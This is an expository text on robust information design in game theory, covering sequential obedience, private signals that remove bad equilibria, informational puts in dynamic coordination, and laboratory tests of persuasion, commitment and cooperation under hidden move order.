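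Private signals can do better still. Take 36 occasions, of which 18 are good and 18 bad, and let the government send these messages:

| Firm 1 hears | Firm 2 hears | Good occasions | Bad occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | "Invest" | 14 | 4 |
| "Weak" | "Invest" | 4 | 5 |
| "Stay out" | "Stay out" | 0 | 9 |

The firms can reason as follows:

1. If firm 1 hears "strong" and invests alone, it earns 14 × 2 − 4 × 7 = 0 in total, so it can invest without relying on firm 2.
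2. Firm 2 hears "invest" without knowing which message firm 1 received. It can count on firm 1 after "strong", which brings it 14 × 4 − 4 × 5 = 36. Even if firm 1 stays out after "weak", firm 2 loses only 36 on those occasions (4 × 1 − 5 × 8 = −36).
3. Firm 1 can therefore count on firm 2 when it hears "weak", and earns 4 × 5 − 5 × 4 = 0.

In the scheme as written, each firm is exactly indifferent about investing at its step. If the government says "stay out" on slightly more of the bad occasions, each firm strictly gains from investing at its step, and in the only equilibrium firms invest after an encouraging message. The average number of investing firms is then just under 1.5, and the government can get as close to 1.5 as it likes but can't guarantee exactly 1.5. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) notes that designers typically face this limit under adversarial selection.

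| Design | Average investing, best equilibrium | Average investing, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the state | 1 | 1 |
| Best public announcement under adversarial selection | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| The private messages above | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best recommendations under favourable selection | 1.9 | 0 |

Merging firm 1's two encouraging messages into a single "invest" would be harmless under favourable selection, but here it would make the design fail. A firm that heard "invest" would put the probability of a good state at 2/3. Firm 1 would then expect to lose 1 if it invested alone, and firm 2 would expect to lose 2 if it did, so both might stay out.

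Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, shows that this problem arises for any designer who doesn't assume that the best equilibrium will be played. The proof uses a game in which each of two players has a target action. One player does best by choosing the target whatever the other does, while the second wants to choose the target only if the first does. If the designer only recommends the targets, neither player knows which role is theirs, and both may choose the wrong action because each expects the other to. If the designer also reveals the roles, the first player chooses the target and the second follows. The extra information removes the bad equilibrium without changing what the designer wants either player to do.

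### Sequential obedience

Morris and colleagues give a general test for whether an outcome can survive adversarial selection. Imagine that the designer draws a random order of the players who are supposed to act, which may depend on the state. Each player must be willing to act even if only those earlier in the order do. If ν(γ, θ) is the probability of order γ in state θ, and dᵢ(γ, θ) is what player i gains by acting when only the players ahead of i in γ act, the condition is

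Σ ν(γ, θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0,

where the sum runs over all states and all orders that include i. This is sequential obedience. It is stricter than ordinary obedience, which lets a player count on everyone who is supposed to act.

In the example, firm 1 comes first after "strong" and second after "weak", so it is first on 18 of the 27 occasions when both firms invest. Firm 1 loses 1 if it invests alone and gains 2 if firm 2 invests too, so its expected gain over those occasions is −1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 0. Firm 2 loses 2 if it invests alone and gains 1 if firm 1 invests too, so its expected gain is also −2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 0. Telling the firms to stay out on slightly more bad occasions makes both expected gains positive. Firm 2 has to come second more often because its cost is higher.

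The firms still choose at the same time, and the order describes only which of them is first to become sure of investing as they reason about each other. Doval and Ely's designer, by contrast, decides the order in which players actually move.

Every outcome that a designer can guarantee in the worst equilibrium satisfies sequential obedience. Under a design that guarantees the outcome, if nobody acts at first and players switch one at a time whenever they strictly gain, the process ends at the worst equilibrium. Each player who switches gains even though only earlier switchers are acting, so averaging these gains over all the signals gives sequential obedience.

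The converse is nearly true. Morris and colleagues assume that there is some state in which acting is best whatever the others do, and that everyone sometimes acts in that state. Sequential obedience and ordinary obedience are then enough. Their general design gives numbers to the players who are supposed to act:

1. The designer draws a starting number from a distribution spread very thinly over a long range, and a random order of the players.
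2. Each player privately receives the starting number plus her place in the order.
3. With a small probability, in the state where acting is always best, everyone instead receives a very low number.

A player with a very low number is almost certain that acting is best, so she acts. A player with a slightly higher number can then count on anyone with a lower number to act. She can't tell her place in the order from her own number, so her expected gain from acting is the average in the sequential obedience condition, and she acts too. The same reasoning applies to each higher number in turn.

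This design may need a very large number of signals, while the two-firm example needed only three encouraging messages. Mathevet and colleagues had already found an optimal structure under adversarial selection for a symmetric game with two firms and two states. It uses far fewer signals than the general design, and again both firms invest or neither does. If both costs in the example were 7.5, a government could get as close to 1.5 as before with three grades of encouragement. Out of 32 occasions, it would give the firms the first and second grades on 12 (10 good and 2 bad) and the second and third grades on another 12 (6 good and 6 bad). A coin toss would decide which firm got which grade. A firm with the second grade would not know whether its rival was more or less confident. Nobody has worked out the smallest number of signals needed for games of this kind in general.

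### The most a designer can guarantee

In the two-firm game, the firms' gains from switching to investment add up to the same total whichever firm switches first. In a bad state the total is −7 − 5 or −8 − 4, both −12. In a good state it is 2 + 4 or 1 + 5, both 6. Economists call such a game a potential game, and the running total of the gains is its potential.

The best guarantee can be found by adding the two sequential obedience conditions. Let x be the probability that the state is bad and both firms invest. If both always invest in good states, the sum gives 6 × 1/2 − 12x > 0, so x must be below 1/4. Both firms can therefore invest in less than half of bad states. Having only one firm invest in a bad state would subtract 7 or 8 times the probability of that outcome, compared with 6 times per firm when both invest, so the government should have both invest or neither.

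Morris and colleagues extend this result to any number of players and states. Suppose the potential is convex, meaning that when some of the players act, it is no higher than their share of the players times its value when everyone acts. Suppose also that the designer's payoff meets a similar condition, at least wherever having only some players act would raise the potential. Then an optimal outcome has either everyone act or no one act. The designer can find it as the prosecutor did, with the potential in place of the judge's payoff. She has everyone act in every state where this gives a positive potential, then adds bad states, starting with those that lower the potential least per unit of benefit to her, until the average potential falls to zero.

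Convexity holds only if the players are not too different. In the two-firm game, it holds as long as the firms' costs differ by no more than 3. The all-or-nothing result is therefore more surprising here than in a game with identical firms, especially because the best recommendations under favourable selection treated the two firms differently.

*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* applies the rule to vaccination. Three people decide whether to be vaccinated, and the benefit depends on which of two equally likely states holds. Under favourable selection, the authority recommends vaccination in both states and expects welfare of 9, but in the worst equilibrium nobody follows the advice and welfare is 0. Under the robust rule, the authority recommends vaccination to everyone in the better state and 68 percent of the time in the worse one, and welfare is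 8.05. In a second example, ten firms decide whether to adopt a technology whose readiness takes one of a hundred values between 0 and 1. Under the optimistic design, the firms are advised to adopt when readiness is above 0.28, while under the robust design they are mostly advised to adopt only when it is above 0.56.

The paper treats the order as real, with the authority privately inviting people in stages. Staged invitations alone do not guarantee 8.05. The authority invites either everyone or no one, so a private invitation reveals as much about the state as a public announcement. An invited person would still lose 0.167 by being the only one vaccinated, so everyone refusing would still be an equilibrium. The authority also needs signals like the numbers in Morris and colleagues' design, which make some people confident enough to get vaccinated whatever the others do.

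### When signals are not enough

These designs rely on uncertainty about the payoffs. If everyone knows the payoffs, players can ignore any signal and play whichever Nash equilibrium they expect, so signals can't remove a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma with T at 8 and a fine of 4, for example, no private message can remove mutual defection. Only a fine above 10 that both prisoners know about in advance can do that.

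A little uncertainty about the fine would help. Suppose it is usually 7 but has a small chance of being above 10. With a fine of 7, a prisoner gains 4 by cooperating if the other cooperates and loses 3 if the other defects. If each prisoner is equally likely to come first in the imagined order, the average gain is 0.5, so sequential obedience holds. Suitable private signals about the fine can then make cooperation the only equilibrium, however rare the larger fine is. The same is true for any usual fine above 6.5. Morris and colleagues discuss a similar result for teams, in which an employer who can offer bonuses privately spends less to motivate everyone than one who must announce them. Such schemes change payoffs as well as information.

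Private signals also fail if players may share them. Morris and colleagues show that a designer who plans for the worst possible pattern of sharing can do no better than a public signal. In the two-firm example, this lowers the guarantee from almost 1.5 to almost 1.29. In games with more than two actions, a version of sequential obedience is still necessary, but they prove its sufficiency only in a special case and leave most of these games open.

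Players may also have private information before the designer announces anything. In *Adversarial coordination and information design* (2025), Inostroza and Pavan study a regulator who publishes the results of a bank's stress test to investors who each have different private information. This private information can help the regulator, because an announcement may convince the most optimistic investors to stay whatever the others do, which reassures those who are slightly less optimistic. The best policy leads all investors to take the same action, but those who stay must not be able to tell whether others are staying because they know that the bank can't fail or because they trust one another to stay. Under some conditions, a pass or fail grade is best.

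Bad equilibria are less of a concern when players want to do less as others do more. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) considers large populations in which no single player affects the total. If the potential is strictly concave in every state, as in models of traffic congestion and of many firms competing in quantities, each information structure has only one equilibrium outcome. The designer can then use plain recommendations. Similarly, signals alone could never move the recurring duopoly from the Cournot outcome, even though it has only two firms.

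### Promising information if play goes wrong

In the two-firm example, the designer had to accept 1.5 instead of 1.9 to be safe. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2023) shows that this kind of loss can disappear if play continues over time. In its model, a very large number of identical players choose between acting and not acting. Each can change her action only at random moments, and everyone sees how many are acting. The designer can release public information about the state at any time.

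Suppose many small firms each pay a running cost of 7.5 while they invest. An investing firm earns 3 times the share of firms that are investing, plus 9 if the state is good. If all the firms are investing and think the probability of a good state is 0.6, each expects to gain 0.9 by investing if the others continue, but to lose 2.1 if nobody else invests. If the firms made a single simultaneous choice, a designer who assumed the worst equilibrium could get them all to invest just under 90 percent of the time. If they have repeated chances to revise their choices, she can keep them all investing with certainty.

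She says nothing as long as the share of firms that invest stays near its target. If the share falls too far below it, she releases a signal that will probably make the firms slightly more optimistic but may make them much more pessimistic. For example, the signal might raise their belief from 0.6 to 0.605 with probability 10/11 and lower it to 0.55 with probability 1/11. The average is still 0.6, as Bayes' rule requires. Koh and colleagues call this an informational put, after the put option, a contract that protects its owner against a fall in price.

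If the belief is above 5/6, a firm invests even if it expects no other firm to. Suppose the belief is slightly below the level at which firms are sure to invest. If enough firms stopped investing, the next signal would very probably lift the belief above that level, and firms that revised afterwards would invest again. A firm choosing now will be stuck with its choice for a while, so it does better to invest. This lowers the belief at which firms are sure to invest, and the designer can repeat the argument by chaining one signal to the next. The argument stops only at 0.5, where investing isn't profitable even if all the other firms invest.

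The designer therefore achieves everything she could have achieved by choosing the equilibrium herself. In similar models without a designer, public news is as likely to help one action as the other, so the ranges of beliefs at which each action is certain grow from both ends and meet in the middle. The designer arranges the news so that only the range for her preferred action grows.

### Why the designer keeps her promise

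Threats that deter people often hurt whoever has to carry them out. If the designer had threatened to reveal the state completely, bad news would have ended investment for good, so she would have preferred to stay silent when the time came. Koh and colleagues avoid this by making the bad signal inconclusive. It moves the belief to 0.55, only halfway towards the level at which investing stops paying. At that belief, the same policy still leaves investing as the only equilibrium, so the designer loses nothing whichever signal the firms receive. The policy protects each firm against the others' loss of confidence without punishing anyone.

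If the belief starts below 0.5, silence doesn't work, and the designer has to release information immediately. Her best signal maximizes the chance of raising the belief just above the level at which investing can be profitable. Waiting makes this harder because, as firms stop investing, the remaining ones need to be more optimistic to continue. In this case she can get arbitrarily close to the best result but not reach it, and at some points she may have a vanishingly small incentive to depart from her plan.

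When the belief starts high enough, the designer doesn't need to commit to a rule for each signal. She could send non-binding messages instead, since she is content with either result. But the players might then ignore all her messages, so this version is safe only for a designer who worries that players will fail to coordinate with one another, not that they will ignore her.

### What the informational put depends on

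The limit on how often players can revise is essential. If everyone could switch at any moment, they might all stop at once, and the designer would have no chance to respond to the first few. Koh and colleagues show that the delays between revisions can be short and vary over time, but there must be some. There must also be a state in which acting is best whatever the others do, because the chain of reasoning starts from that state.

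The players in the main model are identical, and the designer is their only source of new information. Koh and colleagues expect differences between players to make bad equilibria easier to remove, but they don't prove this. They do show that the method can still work when players get some outside information. In one extension, players decide whether to attack a regime and learn something about its strength from the fact that it hasn't yet fallen.

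With a finite number of players, chance alone will sometimes leave too few of them acting, so the designer must occasionally release information even when nobody has departed from the plan. The remaining gap between the worst and best equilibria shrinks as the population grows, but the bound Koh and colleagues prove falls only with the ninth root of the number of players. Halving the bound takes about 500 times as many players, so the guarantee is weak for a group of 20 banks.

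Simpler warnings may suffice in some crises. Basak and Zhou study irreversible attacks and find that frequent stress tests or a timely alert can prevent a run. They add that a timely alert isn't the right policy for keeping an attack small or delaying an inevitable failure. Informational puts also serve those aims, but Koh and colleagues concede that these puts are more complicated.

They also require a stronger assumption about the players' reasoning in one respect. A firm that sees others stop investing must conclude that they will start again after the next encouraging signal. But in the model, rational firms would never have stopped, so the firm must keep believing that the others are rational even after seeing them stop.

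## Testing designs with human subjects

The designs so far assume that players work out what others will do, revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and usually care only about their own payoffs. Experimenters can check how far these assumptions hold by paying people, mostly students, to play the games in a laboratory.

### Hiding the order of moves

Vyrastekova and Funaki tested Nishihara's arrangement, in which players don't know their place in the order of moves and learn only whether anyone has already defected. They compared it with a version in which subjects knew the order. Subjects cooperated more often when they knew the order, although in theory cooperation is an equilibrium only when it is hidden.

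Vyrastekova and Funaki connect this result with conditional cooperation, the tendency to cooperate when others do, even if defecting would pay more. Knowing the order may help people who behave this way. A player who knows that she is third and hears of no defection can tell that two others have cooperated. If she doesn't know her position, hearing of no defection could also mean that she is first and nobody has cooperated yet.

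*Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2023) tested Gallice and Monzón's model with 96 subjects at Lancaster University. In each of ten rounds, subjects joined a new group of four and received 10 tokens each. They moved in a random order and put either all their tokens or none into a common project. The experimenters tripled the total and divided it equally, so a contribution of 10 returned only 7.5 to the person who made it.

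There were three treatments, with 32 subjects in each. In two of them, subjects didn't know their place and saw either the last two choices or only the last one. In the third, they knew their place and saw the last two choices. Subjects said in advance what they would do in every situation they might face, an approach known as the strategy method. The table gives the share who contributed:

| What subjects knew | What they had seen | Predicted | Observed |
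|---|---|---|---|
| Place hidden, last two choices | No defection | 100% | 82% |
| | One contribution, one defection | 0% | 78% |
| | Two defections | 0% | 28% |
| Place hidden, last choice only | No defection | 100% | 82% |
| | A defection | 53% | 54% |
| Place known, last two choices | No defection (last player) | 0% | 60% |

Subjects who saw one contribution and one defection were almost as generous as those who saw no defection, so the threat that is supposed to deter defection was weak. Hiding subjects' places in the order of moves also mattered less than the theory predicts. Among subjects who had seen no defection, 82 percent contributed when their place was hidden and 74 percent when they knew it. In theory, everyone in the first group and no one in the second should have contributed.

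For full contribution to be an equilibrium, the theory requires players to forgive a defection at random 53 percent of the time. The subjects' average was close, at 54 percent, but they may not have been forgiving at random. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 41 percent of subjects in this treatment contributed whatever they saw. Together with others who seldom forgave, these subjects could produce the same average.

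### Sorting subjects into types

To find out how many people followed the theory, Anwar and Georgalos used a mixture model, a statistical method that treats a population as a mix of a few types. It works as follows:

1. The researchers list the types and write down what each would do in every situation. Here the types are people who follow Gallice and Monzón's theory, free-riders who never contribute, altruists who always do, and conditional cooperators. A conditional cooperator contributes when first, and otherwise if at least one person she can see has contributed.
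2. They assume that each subject belongs to one type, follows its rule with probability β and otherwise does the opposite by mistake.
3. For each subject and type, they multiply β for every answer that fits the rule by 1 − β for every answer that doesn't. This gives the probability of the subject's answers if she belonged to that type.
4. They choose β and the share of each type to make all the subjects' answers together as probable as possible.

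Suppose a subject faced one contribution and one defection in four rounds and said each time that she would contribute. A follower of the theory would defect in this situation, while a conditional cooperator would contribute. If β is 0.87, her four answers are about 2,000 times as probable for a conditional cooperator as for a follower of the theory.

The estimated shares were these:

| Type | Place hidden, sees two choices | Place hidden, sees one | Place known |
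|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the theory | 18% | 26% | 26% (includes free-riders) |
| Conditional cooperator | 44% | 24% | 67% |
| Altruist | 32% | 41% | 7% |
| Free-rider | 6% | 9% | – |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the theory describes about a quarter of their subjects. The figure for the third treatment should be read with caution, because no data from this treatment could separate subjects who follow the theory from free-riders. When people know their places, the theory predicts that they will never contribute, and free-riders never contribute either.

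The types also overlap when places are hidden. If subjects see two choices, a follower of the theory and a conditional cooperator choose differently only after seeing one contribution and one defection. Only players in third or fourth place can face that situation, so a subject's answers distinguish the two types in about five of the ten rounds. With 32 subjects, the 18 percent in the first column has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 34 percent.

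A player's type also does not reveal their motive. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that some "altruists" contributed to encourage the players after them, which is close to the reasoning in the theory. The altruists' share fell to 7 percent when people knew their positions, which fits this idea. Other motives, such as a general readiness to trust people, could produce similar choices. The model can find only the types that the researchers listed, and it counts any other systematic behaviour as mistakes.

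Results were less favourable to the theory in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. About 30 percent of subjects fitted it, similar to the earlier share, but free-riding was the most common behaviour.

A share of 30 percent can't sustain much cooperation if many others always defect. If half of all people were free-riders, a random group of five would have only a 3 percent chance of containing none. Followers of the theory defect once they see a defection, so they would often stop cooperating too. Someone who expected this would also have less reason to start cooperating, because there would be fewer people to influence. The theory assumes that everyone follows it and that everyone knows this.

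### Letting people see earlier moves

In an experiment on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Ghidoni and Suetens (2020) found that visible moves increased cooperation more than theory predicts. When two people play repeatedly with no fixed end, letting one move first each time doesn't change the conditions under which cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it does reduce uncertainty about what the other player will do. Moving in turn raised the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. Whatever the order of moves, cooperation was rare when the incentives were very weak and common when they were very strong.

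People may not need to see the whole history of decisions to cooperate. *See No Evil* (2011) studied teams in which each member's contribution is worth more when others contribute. Members cooperated at least as much when shown only the previous person's decision as when shown every earlier decision. Anwar and Georgalos's subjects were also slightly more generous on average when they saw one choice instead of two, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

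The kind of information people receive also matters. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* combines 71 studies of public goods games and 18 of markets with a few sellers. Showing people what everyone earned reduced contributions to public goods and collusion between sellers, while showing what everyone chose tended to increase both. In a simple public goods game, people could calculate the earnings from the choices, so perfectly rational players would behave the same way whichever they were shown. This evidence suggests that a competition authority that wanted less collusion would do better to publish firms' profits than their outputs.

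Experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether giving in sequence is more effective than giving at the same time. Anwar and Georgalos write that most earlier studies found that it was, but *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, which tested Varian's game, found the opposite. Differences between the games explain part of the conflict. In Varian's game, the first person can give nothing and leave the other to pay. In a standard public goods game such as Anwar and Georgalos's, selfish people give nothing whether or not others have given, so a low first gift can't force anyone else to pay, while a generous one may encourage conditional cooperators. A fundraiser should find out which of these games the donors are in before choosing an order.

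### Persuasion and commitment

The prosecutor could reach a 60 percent conviction rate only by announcing an investigation and sticking to it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested whether people know how to use this kind of commitment. The 384 subjects, all New York University undergraduates, played 25 rounds as either senders or receivers, with a new partner each round.

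A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a rule for choosing messages, then saw the ball and could secretly change the rule for that colour. The message came from the announced rule with probability χ and from the revised rule otherwise. The experimenters set χ at 0.2, 0.8 or 1. When χ was 1, the sender could not revise the rule.

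They also varied whether messages were verifiable. Senders could say anything without verification, but with it they had to either report the true colour or send a neutral message that revealed nothing directly.

If senders can lie, receivers should learn nothing without commitment and something with it, as in the prosecutor's case. If senders can't lie, commitment should reduce what receivers learn. Senders without commitment always show a red ball, so receivers conclude that a neutral message means blue. With full commitment, the sender's best rule is to send the neutral message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A receiver who gets that message thinks red and blue equally likely, as she would after "red" under the best rule when senders can lie.

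Fréchette and colleagues measured how much senders revealed by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a receiver who used Bayes' rule. A correlation of 0 means that the messages were useless, and 1 means that they revealed everything:

| | χ = 0.2 | χ = 0.8 | χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifiable, predicted** | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| **Verifiable, observed** | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
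| **Unverifiable, predicted** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Unverifiable, observed** | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Commitment changed both rows in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. With verifiable messages, the fall was only about a quarter as large as predicted. At full commitment, senders revealed far more when messages were verifiable, although verification should have made no difference.

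Senders understood that they might want to break their promises. With unverifiable messages and χ at 0.8, the correlation was 0.43 for the rules they announced and 0.02 for their revised rules. Receivers understood this too, and were much more willing to act on an announced rule when it was certain to apply than when it applied only a fifth of the time.

To explain the gap, Fréchette and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the senders' strategies into four groups by similarity. When χ was 0.8, about 30 percent of strategies with unverifiable messages and 33 percent with verifiable ones looked "commitment blind", meaning that the sender announced the same rule they would have used with no power to commit. These senders always said "red" if they could lie, and showed every red ball if they couldn't. The same mistake therefore lowered the correlation when messages were unverifiable and raised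 it when they were verifiable. A dislike of lying can't explain both effects, because it would have made unverifiable messages more informative.

These groups, like the types in the mixture model, depend on the researchers' choices, including the decision to use four groups. But the treatments with partial commitment provide better evidence than a single decision would, because the researchers observe the same sender with and without the power to commit.

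The receivers' errors also matter to a designer. In theory, a receiver switches her guess from blue to red as soon as she thinks red is at least as likely. Real receivers gradually became more willing to guess red as the evidence for it grew stronger, so a sender would have earned most by revealing somewhat more than the standard solution requires. A prosecutor facing judges who behave like this should have the investigation clear more innocent defendants, so that a "guilty" report leaves the judge more than 50 percent sure.

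In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) note that senders of verifiable information often withhold bad news about a single feature, and that receivers are too optimistic about what they haven't heard. Their own experiment studies this problem for products with several features.

Outside the laboratory, a researcher may see people's choices but not the signals they received. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) shows how to test for persuasion with such data. The researcher must know the decision-maker's preferences and how often she makes each choice in each state. Mensch gives the exact conditions under which those choices could have come from an unseen sender choosing the signals that were best for himself.

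### Recommendations to two people

Designs for several receivers depend on obedience constraints, which Ziegler (2023) tested in *Persuading an audience* using Bergemann and Morris's investment game. In the first of two experiments, a computer recommended actions to pairs of subjects. Ziegler varied whether investing became more or less attractive when the other person invested, and whether recommendations were public or private. He also varied how often the computer recommended investing when the state was bad, using three levels, two of which satisfied the obedience constraints and one of which did not.

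Subjects followed 78 to 90 percent of the recommendations that the theory predicted they would follow. They followed recommendations in 66 percent of periods when the constraints failed. The constraints therefore predict where obedience weakens, but people don't switch suddenly from following advice to ignoring it. A designer can't assume full obedience even where every constraint holds.

As predicted, public recommendations worked better than private ones when subjects gained from investing together, and the advantage was larger than expected. Private recommendations should have worked better when subjects preferred to invest apart, but the two did equally well. Ziegler gives two reasons. Private recommendations are harder to think about, because each person has to guess what the other heard, and this made behaviour less predictable. Subjects also invested less after bad private advice,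 when the other person had been told not to invest, but not after bad public advice, which both people had received.

These effects could easily cancel the theoretical gain from privacy. In the earlier example with ε at −0.1, the government could get each firm to invest on 45 of every 100 bad occasions with private recommendations and 40.9 with public ones. Adding the 100 good occasions brings the totals to 145 and 140.9. If firms followed private recommendations 3 percent less often than public ones, the advantage would disappear.

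In the second experiment, subjects played the sender. They chose public signals in 55 percent of periods, and more often when receivers gained from investing together. Their recommendations tended to be too aggressive. The median sender chose the structure that would just satisfy the obedience constraint, and senders underestimated how much more often receivers would ignore more aggressive recommendations.

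### What to measure in a pilot

A pilot should show whether a design fails and why. The first thing to check is whether people understand the design. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, subjects had to pass a test on the instructions before playing. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) ran pilot sessions in which senders chose among six ways of revealing information. Receivers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the senders' choices looked random, so Nguyen simplified the task and offered fewer options. Without the pilot, Nguyen could easily have mistaken confusion about the options for a failure of the theory.

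People also need time to learn. Fréchette and colleagues analysed only the last ten of their 25 rounds, and the subjects whose play contradicted Bagwell's prediction about noisy observation were experienced. But Fréchette and colleagues point out that subjects in duopoly experiments collude when they stay in the same pairs, and not when the pairs change at random. A test of whether signals can move firms away from the Cournot outcome should therefore change the pairs, unless the real firms will also meet repeatedly.

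Next, the designer should ask what people believe at each stage. Geng and Guan, in *Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors*, studied receivers who saw the accuracy of the test a persuader had chosen and then saw its result. They asked for the receivers' beliefs at the start, after the choice of test and after the result. The change between the first two answers shows what a receiver infers from the persuader's choice, since choosing a weak test may itself be a bad sign, and the change between the last two shows how well she uses the result. Errors in interpreting the choice had the larger effect for between 64 and 86 percent of receivers, depending on the setting.

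A receiver who misreads the persuader's motives needs an explanation of those motives, while one who can't combine probabilities needs help with the arithmetic. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) separate these two problems by dividing receivers into four groups. One group learns what share of senders are dishonest. Another gets a slider that turns a message and any belief about that share into the right posterior probability. A third gets both, and the fourth gets neither.

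In a design with a hidden order, the designer should ask players where they think they are in the order and what they expect later players to do after a defection. The designer can then compare the second answer with what those players do. If the design works, defections will be rare, so the designer may have to use the strategy method to observe enough responses. Anwar and Georgalos cite studies that found no significant difference between choices elicited this way and choices made on the spot.

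The responses show whether the threat of retaliation is strong enough to deter defection. Suppose two prisoners don't know who moves first, T is 8, and a player who hears of a defection defects with probability q. If both always cooperate when they hear of no defection, each gets 5. A player who defects gets 8 if she is second. If she is first, she gets 8 with probability 1 − q and otherwise 0. Her average is 8 − 4q, so the design deters her only if q is at least 3/4. If people in a pilot forgave half of all defections, q would be 1/2 and we would expect the design to fail, even if everyone had cooperated so far.

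The designer also has to find out how much players care about each other, because this changes the payoffs that the theory should use. A good measure is whether people cooperate when they know they are last and everyone before them has cooperated, since they can't be trying to influence later players. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 60 percent of people in this position contributed. The pilot should use the real stakes where possible, because willingness to return cooperation may depend on how much a person gains by defecting.

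Suppose each prisoner values a point for the other at w points for herself. If the other cooperates and T is 8, cooperating is worth 5 + 5w and defecting is worth 8 − 10w, so she prefers to cooperate if w is at least 0.2. When T is 12, w must be at least 0.47. Against a defector, she still prefers to defect unless w is much higher. Two prisoners who care this much about each other therefore have two equilibria even when they move at the same time, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. To reach the first, each needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate, which a public announcement might provide. Letting the second prisoner see the first one's choice would also work, since the first would know that the second would return cooperation.
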